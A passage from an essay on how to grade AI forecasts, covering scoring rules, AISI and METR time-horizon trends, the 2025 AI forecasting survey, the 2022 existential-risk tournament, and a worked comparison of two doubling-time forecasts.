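|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | 0.36 |
| 20% | Acts | 0.07 |
| 40% | Acts | 0.17 |

She scores best by saying 20%, which isn't what she believes about either case. Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

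She should instead publish both conditional probabilities. If the government acts, the grader scores the 5% and voids the 40%. This doesn't penalize her when the government heeds her warning. But she could have said 90% instead of 40% to frighten the government into acting, and the 90% would not have been scored.

A year without an attack does not by itself show that the warning was wrong or that it worked, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the government had done nothing. The grader can still check the facts behind the warning, such as whether existing systems could carry out the attack in a test. Countries or companies that ignored the warning also offer a rough comparison.

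Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chipmakers turned into a shared schedule. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The forecast should still get a good score, but that score doesn't show that the same forecaster could predict an industry that didn't follow the forecast.

### A measured trend in cyber risk

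Since disasters are rare and people react to warnings, graders often have to rely on measurements of what AI systems could do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

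Over a year, the November estimate implies 1.5 doublings and the February estimate implies 2.6. Suppose a forecaster predicted a doubling every five months, or 2.4 over the year, and the horizon doubles three times. Calculated from plain errors, her skill is 0.6 against the November trend and −0.3 against the February trend. The fair reference is whichever estimate was available when she made the forecast.

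AISI's figures also depend on its definitions. The February estimate is for an 80% success rate and allows each model 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI as saying that the November estimate was the same for success rates of 50% and 80%, so the success rate doesn't explain the change. The token limit matters more, because without it models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so the test can't show where the models would begin to fail on longer ones.

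A separate study by Lyptus Research used METR's method and ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, at a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Both organisations find that progress has become faster, which gives graders more confidence when scoring a forecast's direction. Someone grading the pace has at least four doubling times available and needs the one whose definition matches the forecast.

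None of these series counts actual attacks. Series that do count harm can also mislead, because companies often decide for themselves what to disclose. Suppose 50 serious AI incidents occur in one year and companies disclose 20% of them, and the next year 100 occur and companies disclose 40%. The public count rises from 10 to 40, so a forecaster who correctly predicted that incidents would double appears too low by a factor of two. If companies had instead disclosed a smaller share in the second year, the count could have fallen even though incidents rose.

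Sarma and colleagues note that AI companies may avoid sharing figures on how much AI automates their research, because they fear regulators and bad publicity. Risk ratings also depend on company decisions, so people who predicted which risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models had to guess the company's judgement as well as the models' abilities.

A grader can reduce the error by using only sources that had to report throughout the period, or by estimating the share disclosed and giving a range of scores. If the definition changed midway, it is safest to score the periods before and after the change separately.

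### Risks that may never resolve

For some risks, no outcome will ever show how good a forecast was. If a forecaster gives human extinction a 5% chance this century and it happens, nobody will be left to reward her. If it doesn't happen, her logarithmic score will be only 0.04 natural units worse than if she had said 1%.

One proposal is to score forecasters against other people's judgements. In reciprocal scoring, each group predicts the typical answer of another group, and the closest prediction wins. The 2022 existential-risk tournament used a version of this. A related idea is to ask forecasters to predict what a panel will think years later, when it has more evidence.

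The argument for scoring forecasts against a later panel's answer is that it may be the best available substitute for the truth. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 5% and expects new evidence to move a sensible panel to either 9% or 1%, with equal chances. The average is 5%, so under squared error her best prediction of the panel's answer is her own belief. Forecasters who want to win then have a reason to study the evidence and explain it to others.

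That works only if she trusts the panel. If she still believes 5% but is sure that the panel will say 1%, her best answer is 1%, which leaves out whatever she knew that the panel didn't. Forecasters can also agree and all be wrong. If everyone says 10% when the real risk is 0.1%, everyone gets a perfect score. Sarma and colleagues consider correlated errors a real danger in AI forecasting, because forecasters and AI companies share social circles and incentives.

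Choosing the panel is also hard. AI researchers know the technology, and people with good forecasting records know how to estimate probabilities, but Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how to weight each group. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed.

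Graders can also track how a forecaster's own probabilities change. Someone with consistent beliefs can't expect to revise them in a particular direction, because she would already have made that revision. But graders have to allow for the deadline. If someone gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2040, that probability should fall a little with each year that passes without one and reach zero at the deadline, even if 10% was exactly right. Steady downward revisions aren't a sign of error by themselves, but repeated upward revisions without new evidence are suspicious.

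These methods measure agreement and consistency, so a grader should report their results separately from scores based on outcomes. Organisers can test the methods on questions that resolve within a year or two. If the forecasters who best predict the panel's judgement are also the most accurate, that is some reason to trust the method on longer-term questions, although the panel may be much worse at judging extinction risk than next year's benchmark scores.

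## Grade many indicators together

A forecaster may predict benchmark scores in per cent, company revenue in dollars and public concern as a share of people polled. To combine the errors into one grade, a grader has to put them on a common scale and decide how much each indicator counts, and either choice can change the grade. The best test case for AI is a survey about 2025, because its organizers published the starting values, the forecasts and the outcomes.

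### What 421 people expected of 2025

AI Digest found most of the respondents to its survey through its newsletter on AI and posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with AI Digest and AI Futures Project, counts 421 respondents. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so they were far from representative of the public.

| Indicator | Start, before o3 | Start, after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
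|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
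| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.45% | same | 2% | 0.625% |

The table has two starting columns because OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while people were still answering. Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the outcome, and the median made after it was about 10% above. The overall median was very close to the outcome because it fell between the two.

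Some outcomes are also less certain than they appear in the table. Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld score of 66.3% and later corrected it, and the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks.

The revenue forecast was 0.93 doublings short, the largest miss among the forecasts that were too low, partly because the starting value used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion and thinks she got there by multiplying the value she was shown. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from that starting value. If most respondents did the same as Cotra, the old figure explains about half of the miss in doublings, and the other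 half comes from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

### Put the errors on one scale

The simplest way to combine different kinds of indicators is to calculate a skill score for each and take the average. If we use plain errors, with "no change" from the later starting values as the reference forecast, the five benchmarks have skill scores of 0.94, 0.23, 0.57, 0.74 and 0.96. Revenue, measured in doublings, has a score of 0.66. The average of the six is 0.68.

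Adding public concern lowers the average to −0.39. The forecast for it was 1.4 percentage points too high, while the reference, "no change", missed by less than 0.2 points, so the forecast's skill is −6.9. This one poll question, on which little changed, outweighs all the other indicators. Averaging skill scores also gives forecasters a reason to move their answers towards the reference, because an error lowers the score most when the reference turns out to be nearly right.

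It is better to divide each error by a scale fixed in advance, such as the amount by which the reference has typically missed in past years. With a weight w and a scale s for each indicator,

total skill = 1 − Σ w × (forecast error / s) / Σ w × (reference error / s).

A grader who wants to reward honest answers should rank forecasters by the upper sum alone and report the skill afterwards, since the lower sum still depends on the outcome.

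Suppose the grader had chosen scales of 20 points for the percentage benchmarks, 0.3 for RE-Bench, 1.5 doublings for revenue, and 0.5 points for public concern.

| Part | Scaled error of the forecast | Scaled error of "no change" | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, average | 0.42 | 1.56 | 0.73 |
| Revenue | 0.62 | 1.80 | 0.66 |
| Public concern | 2.75 | 0.35 | −6.9 |

If all seven indicators count equally, the total skill is 0.45. If the benchmarks together get half the weight and the other two indicators get a quarter each, it is 0.20. Equal weights suit someone who mainly cares about capabilities, since five of the seven indicators measure them. The other set suits someone who cares equally about capabilities and AI's effects. Neither set is wrong, so the weights need to be recorded before the results are. The weights for *AI 2027* were not. The total should always appear with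 the table of parts, because 0.45 alone doesn't show that six forecasts were useful and one was much worse than nothing.

Adding up raw errors is also a choice of weights. For the four percentage benchmarks, averaging the separate skills gives 0.62, while adding the errors first and then dividing gives 0.67. The second calculation gives Cybench and OSWorld 79% of the weight because they moved furthest. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) shows how large this effect can be, using simulated weather on two islands. The forecasts were random for the first island and good for the second, and the score gives 0 to random forecasts and 1 to perfect ones.

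When hot days were about equally rare on both islands, the combined score was 0.19, roughly midway between the islands' separate scores. The researchers then made the second island's weather more variable, so that 26% of its days were hot instead of 3%. The combined score rose to 0.50, close to the second island's separate score of 0.53, even though the forecasts for the first island were still useless.

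### Correlation across indicators

A grader might instead ask whether the forecasters knew which indicators would do well and which would lag. Pattern correlation seems well suited to this question. It treats the indicators as points on a map and correlates their predicted values with their observed ones. The four percentage benchmarks are the natural place to try it because they share a unit.

| What the grader compares | Correlation of forecast and outcome |
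|---|---|
| Levels at the end of 2025 | 0.81 |
| Gains since the start, before o3 | −0.19 |
| Gains since the start, after o3 | 0.92 |

The three rows use the same forecasts and outcomes but different starting values. The forecasts were 7.1 points too high for SWE-bench, and 20, 12.6 and 0.7 points too low for Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath respectively. The respondents appear to have had a good sense of the pattern, none at all, or an excellent one, depending on which starting values the grader uses.

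The 0.81 for levels mostly reflects what everybody knew at the start, that FrontierMath was hard and SWE-bench was well on the way to being solved. A forecast that every score would stay at its pre-o3 value correlates at 0.89 with the outcome, which is higher than the survey's correlation.

Hamill and Juras describe the same problem in weather forecasting, where graders often pool places with different climates. Suppose it rains on 90% of days on one island and on 10% of days on another, and a forecaster always forecasts those two rates. Her Brier score is 0.09 on each island. A grader who pools the islands finds that it rained on half of all days and uses 50% as the reference, which scores 0.25. The grader then credits her with a skill of 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, although her skill is zero when measured against each island's own rate. In their simulation, the false skill kept growing as the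 two climates became more different. They advise graders to calculate skill separately for each climate before averaging, and to check first that the reference itself scores zero, a check that the correlation of levels fails badly.

Subtracting the starting values removes the known differences, but the result then depends on which starting values the grader picks. The o3 announcement raised the starting value by 16.7 points for SWE-bench and 22 for FrontierMath. Using the later values therefore lowers both the predicted and the actual gains on those benchmarks by the same amounts. SWE-bench and FrontierMath then have small gains in both rows, while the other two benchmarks have large ones, which produces the 0.92.

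Each answer should be graded from the starting value its author could have seen. Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement, so hers should be graded against the earlier column. The published median combines answers given before and after the announcement, so neither column is right for it.

Four points would be too few even with a fixed start. By the method used earlier for short curves, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.68 to nearly 1 for the levels, from −0.97 to 0.94 for the earlier gains and from −0.33 to nearly 1 for the later ones. Epoch AI's correction of a single result, OSWorld, moved the correlation for the earlier gains from −0.33 to −0.19. A correlation of 0.5 would differ significantly from zero only with about 16 or more independent indicators.

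The uncentred version, which doesn't subtract the average gain, is steadier, at 0.96 before o3 and 0.97 after it. But it is high mainly because every benchmark rose, as almost everyone expected.

Mixing units makes matters worse. If the grader adds revenue in millions of dollars to the four benchmarks, the correlation of levels rises to almost exactly 1, because the pair of revenue figures, in the tens of thousands, is far larger than the rest.

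### Three risk questions about one company

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its own models in each of four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 65% for model autonomy and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI raised the level in the first three areas. It dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, which voided that question.

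The Brier scores for the three are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.1225, for a mean of 0.2575. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the respondents did. But this result depends on the weapons question. If OpenAI had left that level unchanged, the mean would have been 0.12. Epoch AI thinks that respondents underestimated how much AI models could help people without expert training to create such weapons. That specific mistake is worth knowing about, but it is little evidence of how well they judge risk in general.

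The questions are also closely related. OpenAI made all three decisions about the same family of models and under the same rules, so becoming more cautious could have led it to raise every level at once. If the three had been independent, the respondents' medians would have implied an 11.7% chance of this result (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.65), and the coin would have implied 12.5%. If the levels tended to rise together, the same medians are consistent with a chance of up to 30%. The respondents answered each question separately, so we can't tell which of these they had in mind.

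### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had more questions and a longer wait for them to resolve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 169 experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions) made forecasts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

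The institute reports differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which lets it compare people across questions with different units. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. This scale ranks people against each other but doesn't show how far their forecasts were from the outcomes. On AI, the forecasts were often far off.

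| AI result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The average probability given to what happened is easy to read, but it isn't a proper score because it rewards overclaiming, as an unsquared error does. The logarithmic score ranks the two groups the same way here, with 2.2 for the experts and 3.7 for the superforecasters (lower is better).

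In climate technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On all six of these questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate, a difference that is hidden when all 38 questions are scored together because the two groups nearly tie.

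Another experiment supports the finding about superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues describe a series of benchmark forecasts that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin, and continued to do so in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. However, the two results overlap because both include the MATH benchmark.

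Individual participants in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The median of all their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The choice of questions therefore weighted the results in favor of "no change", which would have done badly on a list of only AI benchmarks.

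The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk to trust. Before the results came in, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, most of all about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Short-term accuracy didn't settle the disagreement, because its correlations with beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero and none was significant.

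With 169 people, a correlation beyond about 0.15 in either direction would normally have been significant, so a strong link is unlikely. A weak link could have gone undetected, because 38 questions give a noisy measure of a person's accuracy. If half of the variation in the scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would have shown up as about 0.14.

### Counting hits

Most public gradings of AI forecasts just count hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, has graded 69 of them since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit, and 67% if they count as full hits. The spread is wider for the ten predictions made in 2025 (20%, 45% and 70%) because five of them were partials.

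To its credit, the report never edits a prediction and prints a reason with each verdict, so readers can see what the labels cover. One forecast was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. The report counted this as a hit because the model Kimi K3 came first on one web development leaderboard in July 2026. Another forecast was that opposition to data centres would sway the 2026 elections. The report graded this as partial, worth half a point, because opposition had become a campaign issue. The elections had not happened yet, so the forecast was still open and it was too early to award half a point.

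The authors say their misses have "Timing, more than direction" in common. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The grade is correct under the rules, but it counts the same as a miss for a prediction that never came true. Recording the lag of about three years would have been much more informative.

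Counting hits also hides the size of each error. Suppose a grader had scored the 2025 survey by counting a hit whenever the outcome reached the median forecast. Five of the seven forecasts would have been hits, including revenue, where the median was barely half the real figure. A revenue forecast of $5 billion would have been a hit too, so this rule rewards low forecasts. If a hit instead meant a forecast within 10% of the outcome, the three hits would be RE-Bench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench, although SWE-bench was a miss under the first rule.

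A hit rate also needs a baseline. The State of AI Report points out that many of its predictions are long shots, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". That is right, but without a probability for each prediction, nobody can work out whether 48% is good. It is impressive if an informed outsider would have given the predictions a 25% chance on average, but poor if the outsider would have given them 60%.

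Scorecards for long-range essays tend to use less precise labels. *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argued that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. One scorecard two years later rates three of its predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It gives the same "on track" label to computing power, which had grown roughly as he predicted, and investment, which had grown faster than he predicted. The scorecard leaves out his projection for AI revenue, which was about $100 billion when the actual figure was $60 billion or less. It marks as wrong his claim that freely available models would fade, because they had stayed within three to six months of the best closed ones. A reader objected that the closed models still led, so the verdict depends on how one reads "fade". Scoring the gap in months would have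 left less room for dispute.

### How many cases are there?

Related indicators repeat some of the same information. Suppose the errors on n indicators are equally large and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of one error, the same as for

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks are worth 1.7 cases and twenty are worth 1.9. However many the grader adds, the number never reaches 2.

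The four AI results from the tournament all depended on how fast language models improved. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. If they amount to a single case, the ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8, which is a mild reason to prefer the experts.

The relevant correlation, ρ, is between forecast errors, and one year of results isn't enough to estimate it. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on one of the survey's five benchmarks tend to do well on the others, which suggests a substantial correlation. But respondents' forecasts were too high on SWE-bench and too low on the other four. A grader can try several values of ρ and check whether the verdict changes.

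Resampling gives an interval for a total without a formula for its variance. The grader draws questions at random from the list, putting each one back, until the sample is as long as the original, then recalculates the total. Each question's forecast error, reference error and weight must stay together in the draw. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the totals form the interval. *The copier line*, an analysis of the public ForecastBench ranking of forecasting systems, uses 2,000 rounds for every system with at least 50 resolved questions from prediction markets, after adjusting for question difficulty.

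The average skill on the four percentage benchmarks is 0.62, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.86. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the method can only resample the same four benchmarks, which allows just 256 possible draws.

When questions come in related groups, the grader should resample whole groups to estimate the uncertainty in a score. For the State of AI Report's strict hit rate of 48%, treating all 69 predictions as independent gives an interval of 36% to 60%. Resampling whole years gives a slightly narrower interval, so there is no sign that predictions from the same year tend to succeed or fail together, though eight years is a small sample. Grouping by subject might give a different result.

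Respondents also don't count as separate cases, because they all forecast the same outcomes. In the 2025 survey, 149 people gave a usable 80% range for RE-Bench, and 86.6% of those ranges contained the outcome. For revenue, 57.7% of 111 ranges did. Each percentage depends on a single outcome, so a slightly different year for AI companies could have changed the revenue figure a lot. Resampling the 421 respondents would show how stable their median is, but not how accurate it would be in another year. Measuring its accuracy across years requires more rounds of the survey. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second round, with questions again covering benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

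## A complete grading of two forecasts of AI task length

Suppose one forecaster says in early 2025 that the time horizon of the best AI models will double every 207 days, and another says every 122 days. Nine months later, the first forecast predicts 150 minutes, the second predicts 283, and the best model's actual time horizon is 320. The second forecast is clearly closer, but the two would tie if both had started seven weeks later.

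### The two forecasts

Both forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025. It was the newest model in METR's first trend, and METR's January 2026 table gives it a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes.

The 207-day doubling time for 2019 to 2025 comes from the later version of METR's paper. The March 2025 version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), gives 212 days. Using 212 would lower the slower forecast's skill against "no change" by only 0.01.

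The rival forecast, a doubling every 122 days, is hypothetical. That is about four months, the pace Newsroom America reports for METR's plot before November 2026. Kwa and colleagues said that progress might have sped up in 2024, and they give a doubling time of 104 days for models released that year. But they had much less confidence in this recent trend because it was based on six models. *METR Time Horizons* describes their suggestion as a doubling every three to five months. A forecaster could therefore have chosen 122 days at the time, but the grader chose both that figure and the starting model knowing how 2025 turned out.

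The outcomes are the three later record-holders in the January table: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table also lists Claude Opus 4 at 101 minutes, but o3 had already done better.

### From minutes to doublings

The grader divides the days since the start by each forecast's doubling time to get the forecast in doublings. To get the outcome, the grader divides the measured horizon by 60 and takes the base-2 logarithm. GPT-5 came out after 164 days, so the forecasts for it are 164/207 = 0.79 and 164/122 = 1.34, and the outcome is log₂(214/60) = 1.83.

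| Model | Release date in 2025 | Days since start | Horizon in minutes | Outcome in doublings | 207-day forecast | 122-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April | 51 | 121 | 1.01 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 164 | 214 | 1.83 | 0.79 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 273 | 320 | 2.42 | 1.32 | 2.24 |

Both forecasts are too low for all three models.

### Every doubling time gets the same correlation

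If t is the number of days since the start and d is the doubling time, the forecast in doublings is t/d. Its departure from its own average is (t − t̄)/d. In Pearson's formula, d then divides both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

r = Σ(t − t̄)(o − ō) / √[Σ(t − t̄)² × Σ(o − ō)²].

The three dates differ from their mean by −111.7, 1.3 and 110.3 days, and the outcomes differ from theirs by −0.742, 0.081 and 0.661 doublings. The numerator of the correlation is 155.9 and the denominator is √(24,645 × 0.994) = 156.5, so r is 0.996.

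Every forecast of steady doubling has that same correlation, including the 207-day and 122-day forecasts. Someone who had predicted a doubling every day would have been about 270 doublings too high by November and would still have scored 0.996. The correlation shows only that the three outcomes lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, not which forecaster had the right slope.

When task length is measured in minutes, the two correlations do differ, because the forecasts curve upwards at different rates. The correlation is 0.998 for the 207-day forecast and 0.992 for the 122-day forecast, so the less accurate forecast has the slightly higher correlation.

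### Skill

The errors below are forecast minus outcome, in doublings.

| Forecast | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −1.01 | −1.83 | −2.42 | 3.41 |
| 207 days | −0.77 | −1.04 | −1.10 | 0.96 |
| 122 days | −0.59 | −0.49 | −0.18 | 0.21 |

For the 122-day forecast, the squared errors are 0.353, 0.240 and 0.031, which average 0.208. The skill scores against "no change" are

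207 days: 1 − 0.958/3.407 = 0.72

122 days: 1 − 0.208/3.407 = 0.94.

Against the 207-day forecast, a harder reference than "no change", the 122-day forecast has a skill of 1 − 0.208/0.958 = 0.78.

Splitting the mean squared error into bias and spread checks the arithmetic. For the 207-day forecast, the squared mean error (0.937) plus the variances of the forecast (0.192) and the outcome (0.331), minus the correlation term (0.502), equals 0.958, as before.

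Any doubling time from three to five months would have beaten the 207-day forecast, so the win doesn't depend on picking exactly 122 days. The 104-day doubling time in METR's paper would have done better than 122 days, with a mean squared error of 0.13 and a skill of 0.87 against the 207-day forecast. No other steady pace from the same start would have done noticeably better, since the best-fitting doubling time is 103 days.

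### Timing

The 207-day forecast takes 2.415 × 207 = 500 days to reach 320 minutes, in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 reached that level after 273 days, so the lag is −227 days, negative because this was earlier than forecast. The 122-day forecast takes 295 days to reach the same level, so its lag is −22 days.

| Model | Lag, 207-day forecast | Pace multiplier, 207-day forecast | Lag, 122-day forecast | Pace multiplier, 122-day forecast |
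|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −158 days | 4.1 | −72 days | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | −216 days | 2.3 | −60 days | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −227 days | 1.8 | −22 days | 1.1 |

Most of the 207-day forecast's lag arose in the first seven weeks, when o3 doubled the record. The lag grew by only 69 days over the next seven months. The final multiplier of 1.8 therefore reflects an early jump followed by growth close to the predicted pace, and it would be a poor guide to later dates.

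### Probabilities

Neither forecast came with a probability distribution. Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days for their doubling time, which implies a forecast of 128 to 181 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in the past trend, not changes of pace or the scatter of individual models around the trend line, so treating it as the full forecast would overstate METR's confidence.

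Suppose instead that each forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling. For an error of e doublings, the CRPS is then

CRPS = e(2Φ(e) − 1) + 2φ(e) − 1/√π,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability below a given value. For Claude Opus 4.5, the CRPS is 1.234 − 0.564 = 0.67 for the 207-day forecast and 0.810 − 0.564 = 0.25 for the 122-day forecast, and lower is better. The averages over all three models are 0.59 and 0.31.

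The standard deviation is the grader's assumption. Halving it changes the scores for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.82 and 0.14, which leaves the ranking the same but makes the evidence for the 122-day forecast look much stronger. If the three outcomes are treated as independent, a standard deviation of one doubling makes them about 3 times as likely under the 122-day forecast as under the 207-day one. A standard deviation of half a doubling makes them about 90 times as likely. A forecaster who wants credit for being right should therefore publish a range.

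### Start from o3 instead

If both forecasts start from o3's 121 minutes on 16 April, two outcomes remain.

| Model | Outcome in doublings since o3 | 207-day forecast | 122-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.40 | 1.07 | 1.82 |

The mean squared error is 0.093 for the forecast with a 207-day doubling time and 0.092 for the one with a 122-day doubling time, so the faster forecast's skill relative to the slower one falls from 0.78 to 0.01. The horizon doubled every 158 days from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, which is between the two forecasts.

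Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the easier starting point to defend, because it was the newest model when METR published its trend. A third option is to start from the fitted trend line. Kwa and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above that line, so starting from it would have made the 207-day forecast even lower.

The size of the o3 jump is uncertain. It is 1.01 doublings on the January tasks and 0.75 on the original tasks (from 56 to 94 minutes). When METR reran the original tasks with its new testing software, the jump shrank to 0.40 doublings (from 59 to 78 minutes). METR found that o3 did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because of how that software prompted the model.

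### Grade on the original tasks

METR estimated its 2025 trend on the original tasks, which is a good reason to grade the forecasts on them. On those tasks, the starting horizon is 56 minutes, and the three later models have horizons of 94, 138 and 289 minutes. The mean squared error is 0.54 for the 207-day forecast and 0.04 for the 122-day forecast, and the 122-day forecast's skill against the 207-day one rises to 0.92.

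The original series also includes three record-holders missing from the January one: Grok 4 at 109 minutes, Claude Opus 4.1 at 114 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173. Including them gives a skill of 0.70. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out on 19 November, five days before Claude Opus 4.5. Its result was closer to the 207-day forecast, which was 0.33 doublings too low, than to the 122-day forecast, which was 0.57 doublings too high. If the grading had stopped just before Claude Opus 4.5, the skill would have been 0.29.

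### Errors in the measurements

METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of 2.1 doublings, while the two forecasts for it are 0.9 doublings apart. The forecasts would score equally if the true value were 206 minutes, which is inside the interval. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's test cannot separate models over short periods because its intervals are so wide.

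The objection is sound for a single model but weaker for growth between models. According to Kwa and colleagues, the errors are highly correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. If all four horizons are too high by the same factor, the number of doublings since the start doesn't change. Taking the lower end of every interval, including the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives the 122-day forecast a skill of 0.72 against the 207-day one. Taking every upper end gives the same skill.

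An error in the starting value alone would affect the result more. The 207-day forecast would win if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon were above about 96 minutes and the other three values were correct. METR's interval for that model is 32 to 106 minutes.

If anything, the mistake METR corrected in March 2026 raised the slower forecast's score relative to the faster one's. According to METR, it made the fitted curves of success against task length too shallow, which overstated the horizons of strong models. If all three outcomes fall by 20%, the largest correction METR reports, and the start stays at 60 minutes, the 122-day forecast's skill against the 207-day one rises from 0.78 to 0.91. It rises because the 122-day forecast would then be only slightly too low for o3 and GPT-5, and slightly too high for Claude Opus 4.5.

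The choice of curve could matter more. METR finds that reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 208 minutes, almost exactly the value at which the two forecasts score equally. With the other two outcomes unchanged, the overall skill would still be 0.58.

The three outcomes also share one set of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original set, although most of the progress in 2025 fell in that range. If the three outcomes count as one outcome, they are about 1.5 times as likely under the 122-day forecast as under the other, instead of 3 times.

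Waiting helps, because the two forecasts move apart by one doubling every 297 days. After 624 days, in November 2026, they will be 2.1 doublings apart, which is the width of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update with longer tasks that same month. A grader who uses the update also needs a horizon for the starting model on the new tasks.

### A later model as a check

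Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about 350 days after the start. METR gives it a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction, or 3.6 doublings from the start. The 207-day forecast predicts a little over 3 hours, which is 1.9 doublings too low and below the 5-hour lower end of METR's interval. The 122-day forecast predicts a little over 7 hours, which is 0.7 doublings too low.

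This comparison mixes a corrected outcome with an uncorrected start, so it doesn't belong in the main score. It also depends on a few public tasks. Without them, the horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly what the 122-day forecast predicts. The faster forecast is closer with or without those tasks, so the result for Claude Opus 4.5 is less likely to have been luck.

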